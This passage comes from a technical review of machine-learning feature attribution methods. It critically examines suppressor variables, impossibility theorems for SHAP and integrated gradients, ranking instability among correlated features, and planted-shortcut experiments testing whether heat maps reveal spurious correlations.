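Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland treated the assumption that features are independent as a source of error. They developed ways to estimate the conditional version by drawing the unknown features from distributions that fit the known ones. Christopher Frye and colleagues, who also use conditional averages, object that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible data points.

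Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, as their loan and gene experiments suggested. They add that conditional scores can reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though simply checking correlations can do this too. Even for the gene problem, they found a faster solution than conditional SHAP. They trained a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and computed interventional values for that model. This method recovered the true genes about as well, and the model took seconds to fit.

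Janzing's argument is right about entries on a form. But a pay raise might change other entries too, and tracing those effects requires causal knowledge that neither version of SHAP contains.

Kumar and colleagues reject both versions as general measures of importance, partly because some problems remain even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. For example, if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same score. With x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although a small change to x2 would change the output 100 times as much as the same change to x1.

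Their second example has a single feature, again standardised, and a model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, so the feature's score is 2. Someone who saw this large positive score might try to raise x further, but the output is already at its peak, so any change to x would lower it.

### Why suppressors get credit

For a linear model, most common attribution methods compute their scores from the weights. The gradient is the weight. Integrated gradients multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, and interventional SHAP multiplies it by the feature's distance from its average. Because the model is already linear, LIME's linear approximation recovers roughly proportional weights. All four methods therefore assign importance to suppressors, which get non-zero weights because they cancel noise.

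The earlier two-sensor classifier had the output x1 − 1.01 × x2, where x2 was pure noise. Take a case from class +1 in which the noise has raised both readings by 1, so that x1 = 2 and x2 = 1:

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2, the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero | 2 | −1.01 |
| Interventional SHAP | 2 | −1.01 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.17 | −0.18 |
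| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The conditional figures come from formulas that Wilming and colleagues derived. Accounting for correlations reduces the suppressor's score here but does not remove it. On its own, x2 does not help predict the output, but it improves a prediction made from x1, and SHAP averages x2's contribution over both orders of adding the two features.

Wilming and colleagues found the same problem in other kinds of methods. Permutation importance is above zero for the suppressor because shuffling it makes the classifier less accurate. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest case with a different decision. In this example, x1 would fall from 2 to 1.51 and x2 would rise from 1 to 1.49, so a reader might think the suppressor mattered as much as the signal.

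Patterns give the suppressor a score of zero, and so do two methods based on the average output for each value of a single feature. Those two methods give suppressors no credit because they leave out everything a feature contributes only in combination with others. For the same reason, they would also give zero to both coin tosses in the earlier example, where the label was whether the tosses differed.

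Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to neural networks in 2018. One of their methods, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the corresponding pattern value, so the suppressor in the two-sensor example gets a score of −1.01 × 0 = 0. Gjølbye and colleagues report that these methods did less well on non-linear problems with suppressors.

### A correction for non-linear models

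Gjølbye and colleagues call their own extension PatternLocal. It computes a pattern for the local linear stand-in, which LIME or a similar method can supply, and gives more weight to training cases that resemble the one being explained:

score = (weighted covariance of the feature with the stand-in's output) / (weighted variance of that output)

In practice they add a small constant to the denominator to keep the result stable.

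They illustrate the method with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d
x2 = s2 − d
x3 = d

The label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best rule uses x3 to remove the disturbance from the other two features by computing (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1 × s2. When s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, the gradient of this product is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x3 gets twice as much weight as either feature that contains a signal.

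The pattern value of x3 depends on its covariance with the stand-in's output, −x1 + x2 + 2 × x3. The disturbance cancels in this sum (−d − d + 2d = 0), so the covariance is zero and x3 gets no credit.

That cancellation is exact only if the covariances come from the whole dataset. Gjølbye and colleagues go too far in claiming it for any local weighting that depends only on distance. In a very narrow window around the case, the features vary almost independently and by similar amounts, so the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient again. An analyst therefore needs a window narrow enough for the linear approximation to fit but wide enough to show how the features share noise.

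The researchers tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 images of simple block shapes in noise. They smoothed the noise in some images, which turned background pixels into suppressors. They compared each method's heat map with the true location of the shapes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes also moved and rotated, it did best with unsmoothed noise. With smoothed noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but it only matched, and sometimes did worse than, simple filters that highlight edges without using the classifier. The filters did badly on a second set of images, brain scans with artificial lesions, where PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

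These results probably overstate how well all the explanation methods work, because the researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the right answers, which someone with a real dataset wouldn't have. PatternLocal also needs many similar training cases, preferably aligned in the same way, which is usual for brain scans but not for everyday photographs. The test counts suppressors as wrong answers even if the classifier uses them, as the earlier benchmark did.

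### A theorem about additive scores

The problems described so far come from correlated features or from questions about the label. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some scores can also fail to show how a model's output depends on a feature, which seems to be the task that suits them best.

The theorem covers methods that are both additive and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

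Choose a case, a feature, a range around that feature's current value, and two different ways in which the output might behave within the range. For example, the output might rise with income or fall with it. A user looks only at the attribution scores for the case and decides between the two behaviours, by any rule, including one that involves chance. Let the specificity be the user's lowest probability of being right among all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest probability of being right among all models with the second. Then

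specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and some of the baseline lies outside the chosen range. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

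The proof works by building two models that behave differently near the case and get the same score. Suppose the bank's applicant has an income of 4,000 dollars and the baseline is 5,000. Two models give these probabilities of repayment, with straight lines in between:

| Income in dollars | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4,200 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

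If income is the only feature that matters, an additive method must give it a score of 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 in both models. A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and the score cannot show which model the bank uses. If the baseline is an average over many people, one can adjust the lines outside the range until the averages match. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for any behaviour inside the range and any score, so a score of zero does not establish that the feature has no effect on the output. They mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

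The theorem does not apply to every attribution method. The plain gradient, for example, is not additive, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the range is small enough. They leave the conditional version of SHAP to future work. Later papers sometimes describe the theorem differently. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, wrongly present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

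### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on inputs that test it. The bank can find out whether a small raise would help the applicant by entering a slightly higher income and looking at the output.

They also calculate how many trials it takes to check whether a model responds to a feature at all. Their test picks random values within the range and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. It never reports a dependence that isn't there. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, the chance of missing a real dependence shrinks with every trial.

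For ten pixels of a watermark, an estimated 20,000 or so trials would be enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time. By the same formula, a single feature would need five trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together, so this approach works better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search.

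### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attribution scores can answer a particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* whether an explanation of one decision reveals anything substantial about the model.

One way to test whether an explanation is informative is to start with all the models the developer might have built and keep those that give the right output for the case. The next step is to keep only the models that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a less complex set of models. A set's complexity is how closely its best model can match labels assigned to random cases by coin toss. If the match is as close after the second step as before it, the explanation is not informative.

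An explanation can therefore rule out many models and still count as uninformative. The gradient at one point rules out every model with a different gradient there. But if the model could be any smooth function, we can bend a function that matches the random labels very slightly around that point to give it the required gradient. The bend need not affect any of the labelled cases, so the functions that are left can match the labels as well as before. This holds even if the model is known to stay close to a straight line, as long as it can have tiny, steep ripples.

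An interventional SHAP score depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. SHAP seems harder to satisfy in this way because it uses outputs far from the case, but a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can match the labels in regions small enough to avoid every input that shares a feature value with the case, if the number of questions is unlimited.

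Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative when the possible models are simpler or when the explanation covers a whole region:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | there are limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
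| Some case with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| A rule that holds for most of the cases it covers | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth, or the rule holds for every case |

An explanation that gives the nearest possible case with a different decision is informative even for very complex models, because every closer case must get the same decision as the original. However, the software people use usually searches for a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest. A developer could also make a gradient informative by certifying how little it changes around the case, if the gradients have a known limit.

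Günther and colleagues' own results suggest that they go too far in concluding that, without such additions, one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations of single decisions. Suppose the bank truthfully tells an applicant that it refuses 95% of people with an income below 3,000 dollars and two missed payments. For decision trees of unlimited depth, that rule counts as uninformative, because a tree could still give any decision to any finite set of applicants. But the next applicant who fits the description has a 95% chance of refusal, which is useful to know. Their definition requires an explanation to restrict what the model could do on arbitrary cases, and people often need less than that.

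### Are these only worst cases?

Both sets of results allow for any model in a very large class, including strange ones that no training program would produce. A defender of attribution scores can reply that real classifiers are much less strange. Models A and B above were invented to make a point, and a bank would not expect a small raise to lower an applicant's chances.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against this reply. The first comes from a family of very simple models, a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of an additive and linear score has a 25% to 50% chance of not matching the direction in which the output is moving.

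Second, they trained ordinary neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 test cases. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, every method was close to chance.

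The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because applicants and auditors ask such questions about single features. The image test scored individual pixels, but hardly anyone reads a heat map one pixel at a time. The test didn't show whether the same maps would correctly highlight a larger area, such as a watermark.

Günther and colleagues have less evidence about trained models. They acknowledge that some accurate image classifiers have gradients that change slowly, but they do not yet know how slowly the gradients must change for an explanation to be useful in practice. Their proofs still matter to someone who receives an explanation from a company and cannot examine the model, because that person cannot tell whether its gradients change slowly.

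Someone who can run the model has less need of the scores. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP by averaging over 100 baseline cases and 500 subsets of features, which took up to 50,000 runs of the model for each case. They judged those scores against correct answers that they found by changing one feature at a time and running the model 20 times.

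## Rankings of correlated features in simulations and retraining studies

The theorems about attribution scores apply to a single trained model. When features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can largely replace another, training could often have produced a different model that predicts just as well. The two models may rank the features differently even if the explanation method is correct about both.

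### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a dataset has the same measurement in two columns, A and B, and the best prediction is twice that measurement. Any two weights that sum to 2 will produce that prediction. Least squares minimizes only the prediction error, which is the same for all of these pairs, so it does not determine a unique pair.

Many training programs also penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values:

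| Weights of A and B | Prediction error | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | same | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | same | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | same | 10 | 4 |

Ridge therefore splits the weight evenly. The lasso rules out negative weights but leaves every other split equally good, so the result depends on details of the software. (Both penalties also pull the total slightly below 2.)

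If the lasso returns a weight of 2 for column A and 0 for column B, the zero correctly shows that this model does not use the entry in column B. But B is still informative, since it contains everything that A does, and the model still uses the measurement through A. If B recorded an applicant's sex and A were a near-perfect stand-in for it, the zero should not reassure an auditor that the model's decisions don't depend on sex.

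Ridge can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a third feature, C, varies as much as the measurement and has a weight of 1.5. If the data contain one copy of the measurement, it ranks first with a weight of 2. If they contain two copies, each gets a weight of 1 and C ranks first, although the predictions are the same.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, so least squares usually has a unique solution, but that solution may be imprecise. If two equally variable features have a correlation of 0.98, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

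### The Bank of England simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested how well common methods rank features when the right order is known. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where most correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.2, and a few were stronger.

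They fitted a linear regression, a neural network, a random forest (which averages many separately trained decision trees) and a gradient boosting model (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it). They ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes as one feature varies. Then they compared the top ten features with the order of the true weights, and repeated everything 500 times.

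With independent features, the rank correlation with the true order was close to 1. With correlated features, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten. For comparison, a random ordering of ten features has a rank correlation between −0.33 and 0.33 about two-thirds of the time.

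Cickovic and Serafino take this as evidence that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but their comparison cannot show that, because the true weights belong to the process that generated the data, not to the fitted models. If a random forest relies partly on a feature's correlated neighbours, a method that correctly reflects this will get a low score. The simulation does show that a high rank can be poor evidence that a feature matters in the world. I would also be careful about concluding that mild correlation is enough to cause the mismatch. The few strong correlations may cause much of it, and a feature that is only weakly correlated with each of the other 49 may still be largely predictable from all of them together.

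Testing whether the scores describe the models requires changing the inputs. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, did this with six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will go by air or by land or sea, using data on 5,964 shipments with 47 features. When they set the five features with the highest SHAP scores to their average values, the predicted probabilities moved by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 points for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features. Random features are a weak baseline here because most of the 47 barely matter, but the scores roughly reflected the models' behavior.

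Two models typically shared only about three of their top five features. The destination country had much of the importance in the linear model and the two smaller neural networks, while the shipment's quantity, price, weight and value had it in the tree models and the largest neural network. The models had similar average accuracies, from 83.3% to 86.8%.

### The Rashomon effect

The Rashomon effect occurs when similarly accurate models rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains the models whose performance is within a chosen distance of the best model's.

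How much near-best models differ in their most important features depends on how people build them. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two programs that train and select models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each dataset, they found the feature that ranked among the most important in the largest share of near-best models. That share was usually close to 100% with AutoGluon and much lower with H2O.

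They conclude that H2O users are more exposed to "x-hacking", choosing among equally good models to get the explanation one wants. Part of the difference between H2O and AutoGluon may come from how feature importance was measured, since the scores came from the weights of H2O's neural networks but from shuffling features for AutoGluon's models. Even when models agree completely on one feature, users still have many explanations of the others to choose from.

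*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared two models' SHAP rankings only where both models made the same classification. The rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in more than a third of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Tree models' rankings agreed with each other much more than with those of linear models. Models that make the same classification can still compute different probabilities, so different rankings are not necessarily two explanations of the same behaviour. If two models had the same numerical output for every possible input, interventional SHAP would give them identical scores.

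Retraining the same kind of model can also change the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that when several features are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use keeps an advantage in later trees and so accumulates more of the importance. They simulated five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the leading feature's share of the group's importance grew with the number of trees. That share stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

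That is good evidence that training trees in sequence concentrates the credit. I am less convinced by their explanation, because in the simplest linear form of boosting, fitting feature A first removes more of A's signal than of B's, so B becomes the better choice for the next step.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn these reversals into a theorem. They want a ranking of features to be faithful to each model, so that it follows that model's scores. They want it to be stable, so that retraining does not change it. And they want it to be total, so that it puts every pair of features in order without ties. The proof takes four lines:

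1. Suppose one training run gives feature A a higher score than B, and another run gives B the higher score.
2. A total ranking has to put one of them first, say A.
3. A stable ranking then has to put A first for both models.
4. A ranking faithful to the second model has to put B first, which is a contradiction.

The paper uses the proof checker Lean to verify the argument, along with about 300 other theorems and lemmas, so the argument is correct. But it shows only that one fixed list cannot match two different lists. The paper's appendix calls a generalised version "a one-line observation, not a theorem". The four lines of the argument don't mention correlation. Its practical importance depends on how often the supposition in line 1 is true.

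If two features are perfectly interchangeable and the randomness in training favours neither, each will rank above the other half the time. Two measures of cell size in a breast cancer dataset come close to this, with a correlation of 0.98 and an order that flipped in 48% of comparisons among 50 boosted models. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order was stable. The paper's headline claim, that no ranking can have all three properties when features are collinear, is therefore too broad, because the features must also be of similar importance.

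Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequally a single model will treat two interchangeable features with correlation r. The prediction is a ratio, the larger score divided by the smaller:

| Model type | Predicted ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − r²), which is 5.3 at r = 0.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 at r = 0.9, counting how often the trees used each feature |
| Lasso | infinite for any positive r | none from experiments |
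| Random forest | approaches 1 as the number of trees grows | none from experiments |
| Neural network | no general formula | no measured ratio, but many reversals after retraining |

A Lean proof can show that the boosting formula follows from the paper's assumptions about how trees choose features, but not that real trees behave that way. The measured ratios suggest they don't. The paper does fit a correction for very shallow trees, and it describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

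The lasso prediction assumes that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which is not always true. With plenty of data and a moderate penalty, the lasso gives equal weights to two features that contribute equally and have a correlation of 0.5. It tends to drop one when the two are nearly identical or the penalty is heavy.

### How common reversals are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of its models (at least 3 of the 20) reversed the majority's ranking of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

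A single pair is enough, even one at the bottom of the ranking. This helps explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, which have many more pairs. In the freight study, two retrained boosting models usually shared four or five of their top five features, but retrained versions of one of the neural networks usually shared fewer than three.

The authors call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a pair whose true rate is exactly 10% has only a 32% chance of being detected with 20 models. But a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so in a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs, a few will probably cross it by chance. Most of the datasets come from a collection for comparing algorithms, which may not resemble the data that banks or hospitals use.

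Some of the instability in such studies comes from how the scores are computed rather than from the models. In the breast cancer data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable when the researchers changed both the model and the cases used to compute the scores, but only 102 were when they changed the model alone. Many versions of SHAP also estimate their scores by random sampling, so the scores can vary even for one model and one input, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out. When Caraker and colleagues tested a neural network, sampling alone made 11% of pairs unstable, or 4% with four times as many background cases. Retraining the network made 87% unstable, so most of that instability came from differences between the trained models.

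### Averaging over models

The way out that Caraker and colleagues propose is to stop insisting on a total ranking. An analyst trains about 25 models with different random seeds and averages each feature's SHAP importance over them. For each pair of features, the analyst then computes

Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √25)

and reports a tie if the size of Z is below 1.96. The tie rule is necessary because two averages will almost never be exactly equal.

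Twenty-five models are not always enough. To keep reversals to about 5%, the number needed is roughly 2.7 × (standard deviation / average difference)². If the difference is a third of its standard deviation, this comes to about 25. For the two measures of cell size it comes to about 120, and with 25 models their order still changed 30% of the time. (The authors report no reversals with 50 models, but they only had 50 to draw from.)

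Averaging makes rankings more reproducible. In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues measured the rank correlation between repeated runs on the breast cancer data. It was 0.38 for the usual single best model, 0.86 for simple averaging over random seeds, and 0.93 for their full method, which deliberately selects models that use different features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) reports a similar result for small decision trees. On one banking dataset, the correlation with the ranking from 10,000 near-best trees was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100 trees.

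But an averaged ranking no longer describes the one model in use. Suppose a bank's model gives column A a weight of 2 and its copy, column B, a weight of 0. The two columns would tie in the averaged ranking. The tie fairly describes what the data support, but the bank's decisions would change only if column A went blank, not if column B did. Caraker and colleagues accept this limitation, and for debugging a model already in use, they recommend reporting its own scores with a warning about instability.

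The bank could avoid the conflict by basing its decisions on the average output of all 25 models. The SHAP scores for that average output are the averages of the individual models' scores, so the averaged scores for each decision would then describe the model in use. The bank would have to run and maintain 25 models instead of one.

### Reporting by group

Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score for each group. Caraker and colleagues also suggest this for correlated features. This often seems better to me because a group's total can be stable and still describe the model in use accurately. The weights of A and B always sum to 2, however the training program splits them. In the earlier least-squares example with a correlation of 0.98, the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights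 is 99 times the variance of their sum.

To score a group of features, the analyst has to add the signed scores before taking the absolute value, or weights of 3 and −1 will total 4 instead of 2. A group score also can't show which column the model uses, so a single score for income and postcode could hide the model's reliance on postcode. Someone has to choose the groups, and Cickovic and Serafino warn that this can become a research task in itself when many variables are correlated.

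### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can also rank a single model's features differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered this problem in their daily work. The paper also compared six methods and, according to Sarpong and Commey, found median rank correlations below 0.5.

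One early response, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), was to train models so that different explanation methods would agree about them. This makes the explanations more consistent by changing the model, but it doesn't show that they are right, since methods that agree can share the same fault.

More recent work has traced much of the disagreement to methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if a plain gradient and SHAP agreed. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same baseline, and treat absent features the same way, and then measuring each method's sampling error. They consider a disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

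Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, attribute the remaining differences to how methods handle interactions and correlations. Their example is a model with the output

3 × x1 × x2 + x3 + 2 × x4

where x2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of x1. Take a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. A method that considers x1 alone and averages over x2 gives x1 a score of 0, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that keeps x2 at its actual value gives it 3. If the analyst explains the cases with x2 = 1 separately from those with x2 = −1, both methods give 3. In the same way, x3 and x4 are correlated, so conditional methods give x4 some of the credit for x3, and splitting the cases by x3 removes that difference. GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. It helps most when a few splits are enough, because the reader gets a separate explanation for each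 region.

SHAP and LIME can respond differently to the same change in a model's output. SHAP scores are additive, so any change in the prediction must change some feature's score. LIME's scores are the slopes of a linear model, whose constant term can absorb the change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that grouped ages into bands. The size of the change in SHAP's score for age correlated with the size of the change in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. But LIME's scores for a single input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so random variation may have hidden a real response. An analyst who sees the two methods disagree should therefore first check for random variation by running each several times on the same input.

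## Experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts

When two explanation methods disagree about a model, an analyst usually cannot tell which is right, because nobody knows what the model relies on. Researchers can address this by planting a shortcut. They add a mark to the training images of one class, or a made-up word to the training texts of one class, and train a classifier on the altered data. They then test whether the classifier relies on the shortcut, usually by adding it to new cases and checking whether the output changes. After this test, they compute explanations and check whether the shortcut scores highly. Without the test, they could not tell whether a low score meant that the explanation was wrong or that the classifier did not use the shortcut.

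### Randomisation checks

An older kind of test needs no planted shortcut. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the heat maps of trained image classifiers with those of the same networks after replacing the weights with random numbers. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network learned. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

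Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the pictures might explain these failures. If a picture contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond most strongly to that object, which the trained network should also rely on. They joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of the two. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. So whether a method passes depends partly on the pictures, and a pass shows only that its maps depend on the model in some way.

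### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and distinguish ten dog breeds. For each task, they planted a shortcut in one class. The shortcut was a hospital's initials, a striped pattern or a blurred background, depending on the experiment.

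To measure how much a model relied on a shortcut, they took images that had no shortcut and that the model did not assign to the marked class. They then added the shortcut to these images. The spurious score is the share that the model moved into the marked class. If adding the tag to 100 such hand X-rays makes the model classify 90 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. They did not study models in between, which rely partly on a shortcut.

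They tested four heat-map methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps with an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag, where "faulty" means a model that relies on the tag:

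| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: faulty model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut: faulty against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: faulty against normal model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
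| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high number is good in the row for known shortcuts and bad in the others.

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. The gradient map of a normal model had a similarity of 0.56 to a map of the tag alone, compared with 0.65 for the faulty model. For the dog photographs, the normal model's maps were slightly more similar to the tag map than the faulty model's were (0.76 compared with 0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The tag may have shifted the normal models' outputs a little, which a faithful map would show, but it moved fewer than one image in ten into any class.

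Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation checks, was the best method at highlighting a known tag. It also had the highest false-alarm scores.

The results for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. The auditor sees only images without the tag, and the question is whether the faulty model's maps look different enough to raise suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they do not. This is probably right, but their results do not establish it. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and normal models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which by the paper's own definition means that the maps changed. Such a change would not necessarily alert an auditor, because two normal models might differ just as much after retraining, and an auditor with one model has nothing to compare its maps with.

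All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. The similarity between their maps and the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.35. Even a perfect map would have highlighted the whole background, leaving the auditor to work out which property of it mattered.

The researchers also tested two explanations that are not heat maps. For TCAV, an analyst collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag. The method measures how much the score for a class rises when the network's internal activity moves towards that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal models. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats those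 as concepts, so nobody has to name them first. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's most influential training images included more tagged ones. An analyst would have had to start with a tagged X-ray to notice this.

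### How 200 participants judged the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge the dog classifiers. Participants saw the predictions alone or together with one kind of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

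| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Someone has to define a shortcut as a concept before TCAV can score it, so this result shows that explanations can help people confirm a suspicion, but not that they help people form one.

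The explanations did have some effect on people who had no warning. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Those who saw influential training images gave both a 3, so the images made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart. One-point differences between medians are weak evidence, however. Participants who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model, perhaps by chance.

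### A detector trained on explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that similarity scores like these are very hard to interpret. They invented two heat-map methods, an ideal one that highlighted a planted stripe when the model relied on it and a useless one that produced random noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal method scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. On the measure for unknown shortcuts, both scored above 0.99. This finding may not fully apply to the earlier results, because Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for two random images, which suggests that the two teams scaled their maps differently. Still, it shows that such scores mean little without a baseline.

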